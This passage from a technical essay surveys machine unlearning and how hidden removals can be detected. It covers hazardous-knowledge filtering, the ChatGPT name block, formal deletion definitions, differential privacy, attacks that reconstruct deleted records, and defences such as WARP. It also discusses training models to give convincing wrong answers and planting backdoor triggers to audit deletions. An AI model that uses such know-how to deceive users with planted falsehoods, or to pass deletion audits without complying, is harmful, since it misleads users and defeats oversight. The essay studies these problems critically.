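A confident wrong answer would hide the removal better than a change of subject, and the retrained model gave such an answer about the contract. Few people could detect the error unless they already knew the right answer. But much of the knowledge near a hazardous subject has ordinary uses, and the people who need it are often the least able to spot a mistake. For a nurse who asks how an infection spreads, a refusal or even gibberish would be safer than a convincing wrong answer.

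False answers would mislead students and doctors, because the developer can't choose who receives them. They might also waste the time of someone with bad intentions, but this is conjecture and assumes that such a person would trust a single chatbot without checking.

Training a model to make mistakes is deception, even if its answers look the same as those of a model that makes mistakes because it lacks information. Gandikota and colleagues warn that their method could remove legitimate knowledge without users noticing. A government that wanted to remove a massacre from a chatbot's knowledge, for instance, would have good reason to prefer removal that users wouldn't notice, and in that case a visible gap would protect the public.

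Training a model on falsehoods may not work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had another AI model rewrite scientific papers on hazardous biology with errors a non-expert wouldn't notice, and made a second, more drastically altered version. Adding these documents to their own models' training data did not clearly lower the models' scores on hazardous biology compared with just leaving the real papers out, and further training on the false documents often raised the scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough biological vocabulary to guess better on multiple-choice tests, and that the separate errors never formed a coherent false belief.

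A true but general answer avoids most of these problems. The nurse would learn that the infection spreads between people and that a hospital's infection-control team can advise on precautions. An expert might notice that the model's answers never give details, but nobody would be misled.

### Leaving the subject out of training

A developer who filters the training data has nothing to suppress later, so nothing pushes the model to produce nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,200, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training set. A weaker version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the stronger filter would have dropped from the final stage of training.

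The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. When the models saw all the choices, and the researchers excluded questions that a model can guess from the choices alone, the strongly filtered model got 34.7 percent right, compared with 43.2 percent for the unfiltered model and 25 percent expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

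This leaves a gap that anyone can measure with public test questions. A model that does well on general science but no better than chance on one branch of biology probably wasn't trained on that branch. The gap is modest here, partly because even the unfiltered model had little knowledge. It would probably be wider in a stronger model, whose general knowledge of biology would make the missing part easier to notice.

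As with RMU, the gap in the model's knowledge extends beyond hazardous material. In one test on labelled documents, the term list caught 98 percent of its target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. It includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". A finer filter that removes individual tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, might leave a smaller gap.

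O'Brien and colleagues' models had no chat training, so these tests don't show how a filtered chatbot would word its answers. It would probably guess in normal sentences, as the retrained model did with the contract.

Another of their experiments suggests how an observer could tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave each model a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well, much as a person can look up an answer in a subject they have never studied. Models that had also gone through circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful topics, often failed even with the answer in the passage. Missing knowledge doesn't explain that failure, which points to suppression.

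### The viruses missing from Evo 2

The developers of Evo 2, a model that predicts DNA sequences instead of text, openly describe a gap in its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that they trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* gives safety as the reason.

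The developers confirmed that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 has high perplexity on the genomes of the excluded viruses (random guessing among DNA's four letters would give a perplexity of 4). For bacterial and human proteins, the probability that Evo 2 assigns to a mutated sequence is related to how well the protein works in laboratory tests. Brixi and colleagues found no such relationship for proteins from viruses that infect humans. According to Arc Institute, the sequences that Evo 2 generated for proteins of dangerous viruses in safety tests were "effectively random".

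Anyone can download Evo 2, so an outsider could compute its perplexity for each group of organisms and look for unusually poor results, which could reveal what was excluded. The boundary between included and excluded groups should be quite sharp, because the training data includes viruses that infect bacteria. But the developers knew what they had left out when they ran these checks, whereas an outsider would have to rule out other explanations, such as a group that few scientists have sequenced.

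Evo 2's developers published both the exclusion and the training data, so there was no secret to expose, and the model's scores could at most correct a loose description of the exclusion. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the governance of biological AI models, states that the developers excluded viruses capable of infecting human cells. The actual exclusion is broader, which a test on plant viruses should show.

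### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start to answer, then stop and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Other users reported more such names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor.

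People quickly looked for a reason. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* records two theories: that the people concerned had invoked Europe's right to be forgotten, and that a militant had used "David Mayer" as an alias. Mind Matters quotes a 3 December report, according to which everyone on the list could conceivably have asked for limits on information about them. Many users settled on David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family.

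That guess was wrong. ZME Science reports that de Rothschild told *The Guardian* he had not asked for his name to be removed. OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people "to protect their privacy", but later explained that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name" and fixed the error. Several other names stayed blocked, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the company would not explain why.

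A possible defamation claim is a likelier explanation for the block on Hood's name. Fortune (2023) had reported that he was considering one because ChatGPT falsely described him as guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes. But a legal complaint did not always lead to a block. Another report in the AI Incident Database describes a test in which ChatGPT wrote Mark Walters's name normally, even though he had sued OpenAI for defamation.

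ChatGPT had not unlearned the information, since it would readily discuss "David de Rothschild". The error appeared only when the exact name "David Mayer" came up, which suggests a filter on the text. The case still shows what the public can learn from a visible gap. Within days, users established exactly which words were blocked, but their theories about why were partly wrong, and a man who had requested nothing had to deny it. Someone who finds a gap in a model's knowledge of biology could just as easily mistake an accident of training for a sign of danger.

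### Does it matter if people can see the gap?

Refusals, nonsense and gaps can reveal which domain was removed from a model, but that information is usually public already. Li and colleagues published their test questions along with their unlearning method, and O'Brien and colleagues labelled their filtered models as filtered. An observer who deduces from a chatbot's nonsense that someone removed hazardous biology learns only what the developer had already announced. The US government also publishes a list of the pathogens and toxins it controls most strictly, so the broad outline of what experts fear is public too.

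Specialists treat the exact boundary of what was removed as sensitive. O'Brien and colleagues released their models but, out of caution, withheld the documents that their filter had removed. They note that Li and colleagues had not published their list of excluded keywords or revealed which papers each test question was based on, and that researchers must apply for access to the biology forget set. Several leading AI companies had mentioned filtering their training data by 2025, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed.

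Expert judgement of this kind is also expensive. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on their questions and datasets, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker may struggle to assemble good data on a hazardous subject. If a model's answers revealed which details the experts had singled out, an attacker might get some of that judgement without paying for it.

Someone seeking the removed hazardous knowledge probably couldn't recover much of it from the gaps in current models. To find the edge of a gap, they would have to ask about the details on either side of it, and anyone who can ask those questions already knows much of what the edge would reveal. Current methods are also so imprecise that they remove harmless virology along with the hazardous details. This imprecision would offer less protection as methods improved, because if only the dangerous details were removed, the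 edge of the gap would trace them closely.

How a model fails could matter more than where it fails. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile further training, while earlier safeguards typically failed within several hundred. Nonsense, or failure to use an answer given in the prompt, suggests that the knowledge may still be in the weights. An attacker choosing between two open models could use that clue to decide which one to attack. But developers of open models often publish their methods, so the clue would mainly help with models whose history is unknown.

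These harms are conjecture so far, because none of these studies measured whether a visible gap helped anyone do damage. A developer who has already named the removed domain gains little by disguising its absence and would do better to protect the list of removed documents.

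## What undetectable removal would mean

A developer who wants to hide a removal has to decide whom to hide it from and what that observer may still learn. Formal definitions of deletion differ on both points. A developer can satisfy the most common definition perfectly and still expose the deleted record to anyone who kept the original model.

### The usual definition

Write A for the training procedure, D for the training set, x for the record to delete and U for the unlearning procedure. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, define exact unlearning by requiring that, for every training set and every record in it,

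U(D, A(D), x) has the same distribution as A(D − x)

The left side is the unlearned model, which the developer makes from the original model A(D). The right side is the retrained model. Approximate versions let the two distributions differ a little. If P is the distribution of the unlearned model and Q that of the retrained model, then for every set S of possible models,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ and Q(S) ≤ e^ε P(S) + δ

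This definition resembles differential privacy, which compares training with the record to training without it. Under differential privacy, an ε of zero would mean that the model ignores its data. The unlearning definition instead compares a model that has unlearned the record with one retrained without it, so retraining always achieves an ε of zero.

The original model appears in the definition only as an input to U, so the definition can protect a record from someone who sees only the final model, but it does not guarantee protection from someone who compares the two models. Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted records from models that satisfied the definition perfectly.

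A developer who has thrown away the training data may also be unable to match the result of retraining. Suppose the "model" is the median of a list of numbers, or the lower of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The lists 1, 5, 9 and 3, 5, 9 both give 5. Removing the 9 and retraining gives 1 for the first list and 3 for the second, so a developer who kept only the 5 can't know which is right. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove limits of this kind for several standard learning methods. They conclude that a model designed for unlearning without the rest of the training data may have to store more about its training set than an ordinary model does.

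In other cases the definition seems too strict. Suppose a training procedure selects the 1,000 most useful records out of a million and discards the rest. If someone asks to delete one of the 1,000, the developer could retrain on the other 999. This doesn't count as unlearning under the usual definition, because retraining on the remaining 999,999 would have selected a replacement. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) argues that retraining on the 999 is a valid deletion as far as an attacker can tell from the new model and the stored records. It proposes a definition based on what the system stores.

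### When the final model alone gives the record away

The usual definition assumes that people decide whether to ask for deletion without looking at the model. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a more realistic case, in which Alice tries a new language model and sees no reason to object. A few weeks later, after the developer has processed other people's deletions, the model starts repeating her personal information and she asks for its removal. Her request now depends on earlier models, and therefore on other people's data. Cianfarani and Cohen note that such requests break the guarantee of SISA, a scheme that trains separate sub-models so that retraining takes less computation.

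*Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that this dependence can expose a deleted record to someone who sees only the final model. In the paper's example, the model is the sum of the training data. The observer knows that the data is either −2, −1, 2 or −2, 1, 2, and wants to know whether the middle person's number is −1 or 1. The observer also knows that if the published sum is negative, everyone with a negative number leaves, and otherwise everyone with a positive number leaves.

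| Training data | Original sum | Who leaves | Sum after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 2 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| −2, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

In both cases, the middle person has left and the developer has retrained perfectly, yet the observer can work out that person's number from the last column. The example is contrived, since real observers rarely know so much about the data or about how people will react. But a milder version is plausible. If a model exposes one member of a minority group, many other members may ask for deletion, and the group's absence from the next model then gives observers a clue to the first person's background.

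Chourasia and Shah find a second gap, which involves data that the developer stores but does not publish. Unlearning systems often save partial calculations to speed up later deletions, and these may still contain traces of a deleted record. The usual definition tests one published model at a time. Chourasia and Shah prove that a system can pass this test at every release, for any ε above zero, and still leak a little about the same deleted record each time. Someone who follows enough releases can then identify the record.

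They therefore propose a stricter definition. The developer may not keep hidden stores of this kind, and the unlearned model must be nearly indistinguishable from the output of some process, not necessarily retraining, that never saw the deleted record or any request influenced by it. They also prove that when people react to earlier models, a system can't offer strong protection of this sort unless it also protects the records that remain in the data.

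However, Chourasia and Shah explicitly exclude an observer who compares models from before and after a deletion. They argue that the right to be forgotten doesn't cover information published before the request. Their definition sets strict requirements for every later model, but a system that meets them may still be vulnerable to an attack that compares the two versions.

### Definitions that look beyond the final model

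Gao and colleagues address the two-version attack directly, by defining deletion inference as a game:

1. A referee draws a training set, picks two of its records at random and shows both to the attacker.
2. The referee trains the original model and lets the attacker query it.
3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two records, deletes it and retrains.
4. The attacker queries the new model.
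5. The attacker guesses which record the referee deleted.

Random guessing wins half the time, so a system is secure if no practical attacker does noticeably better. Gao and colleagues played the game 1,000 times per model with a simple attack that picks the record whose loss rose more. On a dataset of 506 house prices, the attack won 99.8 percent of games against linear regression and 80.4 percent against a small neural network. On records of 442 diabetes patients, it won 99.8 and 72.2 percent. The attack succeeded even though all these models came from full retraining and so satisfied the usual definition.

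Gao and colleagues also prove why the loss is such a good clue when training finds the lowest possible total loss. Retraining minimises the loss on the remaining records, so their total loss can't rise. But the original model already had the lowest possible total for all the records, including the deleted one, so the new model's total for those same records can't be lower. The deleted record's loss must therefore rise by at least as much as the remaining records' total falls.

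The attacker in this game knows that something was deleted. Gao and colleagues compare this to a document with a passage blacked out, where a reader can see that text is missing but not what it said. To require that the deletion itself be hidden, one can change the game so that the second record comes from outside the training set.

*Deletion compliance* is much stricter. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines it by comparing two worlds. In the real world, Alice gives a company her data and later asks the company to delete it. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company. The definition requires the joint distribution of the company's final memory and everything other people saw along the way to be nearly the same in both worlds.

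The definition includes the original model in what other people saw, so even an observer who saved its answers must learn almost nothing about Alice. It also covers details that have little to do with machine learning. For example, if a server stores files side by side, the gap left by an erased file can reveal the file's size and perhaps its owner.

For removal to be undetectable, the company must never show Alice's data to anyone, even while she is happy to share it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, point out that this rules out even an ordinary public bulletin board. Once Bob has read Alice's post, deleting it cannot undo his having read it.

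They propose *deletion as control* instead. After the deletion, the company must have a plausible explanation for its stored data that doesn't involve Alice, taking everyone else's messages as given. If Bob copied her post before she deleted it, his copy can stay. In one of their examples, a company starts with a secret random string of bits, such as 0110. When Alice sends 1011, the company flips each of its bits where hers is 1 and stores the result, 1101. It could just as easily have started with 1101 and received nothing from her, so the stored string reveals nothing about her. The company satisfies the definition even though it does nothing when she asks for deletion.

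Deletion as control doesn't forbid a two-version attack, because it lets other people keep and use whatever they learned before the deletion. According to Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, perfect retraining always satisfies deletion as control.

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues are more concerned about the people who stay. In the median example, when the person with the 9 leaves, the new median is 1, which is the private number of someone who didn't request deletion. The researchers' definition requires that an observer be able to simulate all the later models from only the first model and the deleted records. The median fails because nobody can work out the 1 from the old median, 5, and the deleted 9. An exact sum passes because the new sum is the old one minus the deleted number. The sum does expose the person who left, but the researchers argue that people should be free to accept that risk.

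| Definition | What the observer sees | What it forbids | Does perfect retraining always satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual definition | The unlearned model | Any difference from a retrained model, beyond what ε and δ allow | Yes |
| Chourasia and Shah | Every model after the deletion | Learning about the deleted record from those models | No |
| Gao and colleagues' game | The answers of both versions | Telling which of two records the developer deleted | No |
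| Deletion compliance | Everything outsiders ever saw, plus the company's memory | Any sign that the person took part | No |
| Deletion as control | The company's memory after the deletion | Stored data that only the person's participation can explain | Yes |
| Cohen, Kohen and colleagues | All versions | Learning more about the remaining records than the first model and the deleted records reveal | No |

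To hide a deletion from someone who has both versions of the model, a developer therefore needs a guarantee like the one defined by Gao and colleagues' game or by deletion compliance. Both groups suggest differential privacy as a way to achieve this.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the developer trains both versions with differential privacy and draws fresh random numbers for each. An observer holds the two models, m₁ and m₂, and wonders whether Alice's record x was in the training data and then deleted, or was never there. The two possibilities differ only in how the first model came about:

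| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Present, then deleted | A(D) | A(D − x) |
| Never present | A(D − x) | A(D − x) |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the observed models are under one possibility as under the other. The two training runs are independent, so the probability of the pair is the product of the separate probabilities:

(Pr[A(D) = m₁] × Pr[A(D − x) = m₂]) / (Pr[A(D − x) = m₁] × Pr[A(D − x) = m₂]) = Pr[A(D) = m₁] / Pr[A(D − x) = m₁] ≤ e^ε

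The second model cancels out of the bound. The bound already assumes an attacker who knows every other record and can work out how the first model would have behaved without the removed one, with no need for the second model. Real attackers use the second model to estimate that behavior, which is why two-version attacks often work much better than attacks on the original alone.

In Gao and colleagues' game, the observer has to tell whether the developer deleted record a or record b. The first model is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio, leaving only A(D − a) and A(D − b) to compare. Adding a and removing b turns the first training set into the second. Each of these two steps can change the probability by at most a factor of e^ε, so the likelihood ratio is at most e^(2ε).

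If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the ratio is at most r, the observer guesses right at most r/(1 + r) of the time. Ignoring δ, this gives:

| ε | "Deleted or never present?" | "Which of two records?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 4.64 | 99.0% | 99.99% |

These are upper limits, and an actual attack may be much less successful. At an ε of 4.64, the mathematical guarantee alone gives Alice almost no protection from someone who already thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she asked for deletion. It still offers some protection against a search across many customers. If only one customer in 1,000 had a record deleted, the same factor of about 104 raises an insurer's estimate of the chance that any particular customer did so from 0.1 percent to at most 9.4 percent.

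The bound also depends on how many versions used the record. If the developer published k differentially private versions before deleting it, each contributes a factor of e^ε, so the limit becomes e^(kε). With an ε of 0.7 and ten monthly versions, the limit is about 1,100, enough for the observer to be right 99.9 percent of the time. People whose records are never deleted face the same problem, because every new version uses their records again. *Dual-View Inference Attack* exploits this kind of accumulation with just two versions.

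Differential privacy solves the problem of people reacting to earlier models. Once the first model is fixed, other people's requests and the second model follow the same distribution whether or not Alice's record was ever there. So her record can affect them only through the first model, and differential privacy limits what that model reveals about it.

A developer could even publish one differentially private model, erase the training data and ignore later deletion requests. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that this satisfies deletion as control, and there is no second version of the model to compare with the first. But it fails the usual definition once enough people request deletion. If everyone did, a retrained model would have no data to learn from, whereas the published one would work as well as before. Whether the law would allow this is also unsettled. Cohen, Smith and colleagues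 note that the right to erasure doesn't cover sufficiently anonymised data, but that nobody has resolved whether differentially private results count as anonymised.

### Why an updated model needs its own argument

The calculation above multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only because the second training run doesn't use the first model. Approximate unlearning usually starts from the original model, so the random numbers used to train the first version also affect the second.

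Deleting someone's data from a noisy total can reveal that data. Suppose a hospital's patients take 5,000 milligrams of a drug in total. The hospital adds random noise of 37 and publishes 5,037. A patient who takes 62 milligrams then asks for deletion, and the hospital subtracts 62 from the published figure to get 4,975. Each figure on its own hides individual patients about equally well. But both contain the same noise, so subtracting one from the other gives exactly 62. If the hospital had instead recalculated the total and added fresh noise of −12, it would have published 4,926, and the difference of 111 would reveal little about the patient. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues describe the subtraction method as a reasonable way to protect the patients who *stay*.

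They also give a more extreme example, which works like Alice's string of bits. The first model is a random string, such as 0110, that doesn't depend on the data. When a person with the record 1011 leaves, the developer flips each bit where the record has a 1 and publishes 1101. Each string alone is random, so each has an ε of zero. The system also satisfies exact unlearning, because retraining would produce a random string too. But anyone who has both strings can recover 1011 by comparing them. Checking each version separately therefore cannot rule out a leak from the two together.

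Some updates are safer than others. Suppose the developer trains the original model further on only the retained records, and would have done so on the same date even if nobody had left. Given the first model, the second then has the same distribution whether or not Alice's record was ever in the data. That distribution cancels out as before, so the limit of e^ε still holds for whether her record was ever included. To hide which of two people left, the update itself also has to be differentially private. The cancellation argument doesn't cover gradient ascent, because gradient ascent calculates its update from the deleted record.

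For a long series of updates, the developer needs a guarantee that covers all the published models together. Cohen, Smith and colleagues prove that a series with such a guarantee satisfies deletion as control even if the developer does nothing in response to deletion requests.

### Removing a whole subject

Differential privacy is of little use for removing a whole subject, because its limit loosens with every document removed. The obvious alternative, retraining without the subject, meets the usual definition perfectly, but that definition compares the model only with models the same developer could have produced without the data. An outsider is more likely to compare it with other models they know.

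A model without a particular patient's record looks ordinary, because almost no model was trained on that record. But nearly every language model trained on ordinary web text has virology in its training data, so a model without any stands out, even when removal leaves it identical in distribution to one never trained on the subject. An observer with only that model can easily see that virology is missing, but can't tell whether the developer filtered the data before the first training run or retrained later.

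Indistinguishability therefore depends on which models the observer has in mind. This is an inference from the definitions rather than an experimental result, but an objection from Chourasia and Shah supports it. They describe a useless system that answers every deletion request with the same untrained model. That model reveals nothing about any deleted record, but anyone can tell it from a retrained model, so hiding what a developer removed is a separate goal from looking like a normal model.

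How strongly a missing subject suggests removal depends on how many unaltered models also lack it. As an invented example, suppose an observer tests 1,000 large general-purpose chatbots on virology, and developers have removed the subject from ten of them. Those ten fail, and perhaps one of the other 990 fails by accident, so a model that fails has about a 91 percent chance of being one of the ten. Now suppose the 1,000 models are small coding assistants. Developers have again removed virology from ten, but a fifth of the other 990 know no virology because nobody needed them to. About 198 models then fail even though nothing was removed from them, and the chance drops to about 5 percent.

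A developer can't solve this by making the altered chatbot more like ordinary ones. An observer who can ask about viruses will see a difference unless the chatbot answers as the others do, including on the hazardous details. In that case, the developer would have removed nothing. At most, removal can make the chatbot match a model trained on filtered data, which has the same visible gap in its knowledge.

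A narrower removal would stand out less. If a developer could remove only a rare laboratory technique, the chatbot would look like the many others that never learned it.

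## Defences, their costs and the conflict with auditing

Few developers can meet the strictest definitions of undetectable removal, so most defences only try to make known attacks harder. A developer can give users less information with each answer, combine a deletion with other changes, add noise, or rearrange the model's weights. Hiding a deletion also makes it harder to prove, and the person who requested it may want proof that it happened.

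### Showing users less

Chen and colleagues tested several defences against their own two-version attack. The table shows the results for a logistic regression model trained on the Insta-NY data.

| Defence | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Show only the three highest probabilities | 0.965 |
| Show only the highest probability | 0.947 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.635 |
| Show only the label | 0.546 |
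| Differential privacy, ε = 4.64 | 0.519 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.7 | 0.477 |

Showing only the highest probability barely helps, because the attacker can estimate the rest by spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other answers. In the earlier hospital example, the first patient's top probability fell from 0.80 to 0.65, so the attacker compares (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) with (0.65, 0.175, 0.175). The distance between them is 0.184, down from 0.194 with the full lists. The second patient's distance stays at 0.012, so the deletion is about as obvious as before.

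If the model returns only "low dose", both versions give both patients the same answer. However, a doctor no longer sees how confident the model is. The protection is also weaker than it appears from the 0.546. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker can largely recover the hidden probabilities from labels alone, and the later label-only attacks in Qian and colleagues' benchmark scored up to 0.95.

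Temperature scaling still reports probabilities but makes them less extreme. The model divides its raw scores by a constant T, which turns each probability p into p^(1/T), rescaled so that the list sums to 1. With T = 4, the first patient's distance shrinks from 0.194 to 0.057. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. However, anyone who knows T can reverse the scaling by raising each probability to the power T and rescaling again. The score of 0.635 therefore probably understates what an attacker could do if the model reports its probabilities precisely.

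For a chatbot, the equivalent defence is to return text without token probabilities. This blocks the published version of Wu and colleagues' extraction attack, but not an attack that relies on the chatbot's refusals. None of these defences helps once the weights are public.

### Mixing the deletion with other changes

SISA, which trains separate sub-models on separate parts of the data, makes deletions harder to detect as a side effect. If the developer retrains one of five sub-models and its probability for some answer falls by 0.15, the average of the five falls by only 0.03. Chen and colleagues' attack did worse against five sub-models than against a single retrained model, but it still worked. This may be partly because each sub-model sees only a fifth of the data, so one record influences it more. The four untouched sub-models also add no random variation that could mask the change.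 Training on less data usually makes each sub-model less accurate as well.

Deleting records in groups makes each person's deletion somewhat harder to detect. When Chen and colleagues deleted ten of the 5,000 records at once (0.2 percent), the attack's AUC against logistic regression fell from 0.972 to 0.842. But a developer who waits for ten requests keeps the first person's data in the model longer, and EU law requires erasure without undue delay.

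They also tried adding one new record for every record deleted. They report that with ten deletions this lowered the AUC only slightly, from 0.972 to 0.940. This seems inconsistent with the AUC of 0.842 for ten deletions without new data, since adding records shouldn't make a deletion easier to detect. The test still suggests that adding new data does little to hide deletions.

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, an earlier version of their extraction paper, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on a language model. When they retrained it without the removed news articles, they added text on subjects such as economics, law and physics. Even with ten times as much text added as removed, extraction fell only slightly and stayed well above the level reached with the original model alone. The extra text more than doubled the computation.

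The attacker still asks about one passage at a time, and an added essay on contract law hardly affects which word the model predicts after "My doctor prescribed".

### Why noise seems to work in one test and fail in another

The two groups' results on noise seem to conflict. Chen and colleagues trained both versions of their model with differential privacy, and the attack fell to nearly the level of guessing even at an ε of 4.64, where the guarantee alone would let an attacker be right 99 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues added noise to each update while retraining the language model, but even strong noise only reduced extraction to about what could be extracted from the original model alone. With that much noise, the model did barely better on the retained articles than one never fine-tuned on them.

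Both can be true because ε limits how well even the best possible attack can do, and Chen and colleagues' attack is much weaker than that limit allows. A stronger attack might therefore succeed where theirs failed.

Chen and colleagues' noise protected both the original model and the new one, whereas Wu and colleagues added theirs during unlearning, after the original had already memorised some passages. An attacker with a saved copy of the original can still prompt it, whatever the developer does to the new model.

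Model size probably matters as well. When the noise added to each weight has a fixed strength, its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. Chen and colleagues' logistic regression has about 1,500 weights and Wu and colleagues' Phi-1.5 has about 1.3 billion, so the same noise per weight is roughly 900 times as long in total for Phi-1.5. Differentially private training also caps the length of each example's gradient regardless of model size, so the noise can easily overwhelm what the model is supposed to learn.

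The direction of the noise matters more than its amount when defending against an attacker who reconstructs images from the change in weights. Xue and colleagues added plain random noise to an unlearned network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87 to 10 percent, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. The attack still produced close copies of the deleted images, with an average LPIPS of 0.099.

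Their own defence, UnlearnShield, searches for a small extra change to the weights that turns the total change away from its original direction. It penalises large changes and any effect on the model's output for the deleted image. Accuracy stayed at 86 percent. LPIPS rose from 0.0135 to 0.218, or to 0.189 when the attacker knew about the defence. Hu and colleagues considered reconstructions blurry only at about 0.5 or above, so a viewer could probably still recognise many of these images.

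### Moving the weights without changing the answers

WARP, the defence by Maheri and colleagues, relies on the fact that different weights can give the same outputs. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by 1 and then by 12 gives the same output for every input as one that multiplies by 3 and then by 4. But training changes the two differently. For an input of 1, the output's gradient with respect to the two weights is (12, 1) in the first network and (4, 3) in the second, so its squared length falls from 145 to 25.

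The developer inserts moves of this kind between the ordinary unlearning steps. Each move tries to minimise

(squared length of the forget set's gradients) − β × (squared distance moved)

while keeping the loss on the retain set almost unchanged. Shorter gradients mean that the next unlearning step leaves less of the deleted record in the weights. The second term rewards a large movement that has little to do with the record, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn anything by subtracting one version from the other.

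Rescaling, as in the tiny network, preserves every answer exactly. WARP's main version keeps answers on retained data nearly the same, but answers on deleted records can change. In each layer, it finds the directions that account for nearly all the variation in the retained data and changes the weights only at right angles to them. A weight change that preserved every answer could not by itself protect against someone who sees only answers, so black-box protection depends on the changed answers on deleted records or on better unlearning steps afterwards.

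Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six approximate unlearning methods on CIFAR-10. Their black-box attack was U-LiRA, with shadow models that also used WARP. Their white-box attack compared an image's gradients in the original and unlearned models. The table gives the AUC without and with WARP for four of the methods.

| Unlearning method | Black-box, all deleted images | Black-box, most memorised 1% | White-box |
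|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference | 0.545 → 0.516 | 0.649 → 0.598 | 0.642 → 0.614 |
| SCRUB | 0.543 → 0.526 | 0.710 → 0.610 | 0.700 → 0.657 |
| PGU, gradient ascent that avoids directions the retained data uses | 0.636 → 0.631 | 0.910 → 0.875 | 0.659 → 0.533 |
| BadTeacher, which imitates a deliberately bad model on the forget set | 0.725 → 0.661 | 0.902 → 0.865 | 0.938 → 0.907 |

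WARP lowers every score, but some images remain very exposed. The paper reports that WARP cuts the attacker's advantage over guessing by up to 64 percent for black-box attacks and 92 percent for white-box ones. The 64 percent cut is for NegGrad+, where the advantage was already small and fell from 0.045 to 0.016. The 92 percent cut is for PGU, but PGU's scores in the table give 79 percent by the same calculation.

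WARP's drawbacks are modest. It lowered accuracy by about one percentage point with NegGrad+ and hardly changed it with the other unlearning methods, while running time rose by 27 percent on average. Adding noise protected the removed data much less well in the same tests. At the same accuracy of about 80 percent, the attack on the most memorised 5 percent of images scored 0.935 with noise and 0.598 with WARP. The noise also gave no valid privacy guarantee, because the developer had trained the original model without it.

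Maheri and colleagues also gave a reconstruction attacker full knowledge of the rescaling method. The attacker did better when the rescaling varied little and gained almost nothing when it varied a lot. The researchers have not tested WARP on language models.

### Comparing unlearned models with retrained ones

A model that resists known attacks can still differ from a retrained one. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found traces of unlearning inside language models, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tests whether such differences exceed the normal variation between retrained models. On CIFAR-10, every unlearning method fell outside that range on all six measures of the model's internal representations, except one, whose results were unclear on two measures. A retrained model kept aside as a check showed no clear sign of unlearning.

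*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap in a language model with 70 million parameters. Training the model to imitate a teacher that had never memorised the text came closest to retraining. But after every method tested, a simple classifier could detect signs of memorisation in the activations with at least 86 percent accuracy. Imitating a teacher also has limited practical use, because a developer who already has a good model that never saw the text could release that model instead.

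Retraining is still the stronger defence. In a test on news text, *TRACE* exactly reconstructed 51 percent of the deleted samples after NPO and 5 percent after retraining.

### Why the weights can't prove a deletion

The better a developer hides a removal, the harder it is to confirm. A patient who asks a hospital to delete a record usually can't see the training data, and the hospital could save money by ignoring the request. The patient could run a membership attack on the new model, but a negative result might only mean that the model never memorised the record.

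In *Machine Unlearning* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a scheme by Sommer and colleagues in which people mark their data in advance:

1. Before uploading photographs, the user adds a secret pattern of pixels to them and gives them a wrong label, such as "ship".
2. The company trains its model, which learns to answer "ship" whenever it sees the pattern. This is a backdoor.
3. After asking for deletion, the user submits other images with the same pattern and counts how often the model answers "ship".

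With ten possible labels, 20 marked images should produce about two "ship" answers by chance if the backdoor is gone, and nearly 20 if it is still there. Only the user knows which pattern to test for, so the proof need not reveal the deletion to anyone else.

But the user has to plan for deletion before training starts and supply deliberately mislabelled data. The company could also cheat by finding the pattern and removing only the backdoor, while keeping everything else it learned from the photographs. The survey notes that providers can easily detect the simple pixel patterns in the original scheme, though later work hides them better. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites research showing that a dishonest provider can defeat such tests.

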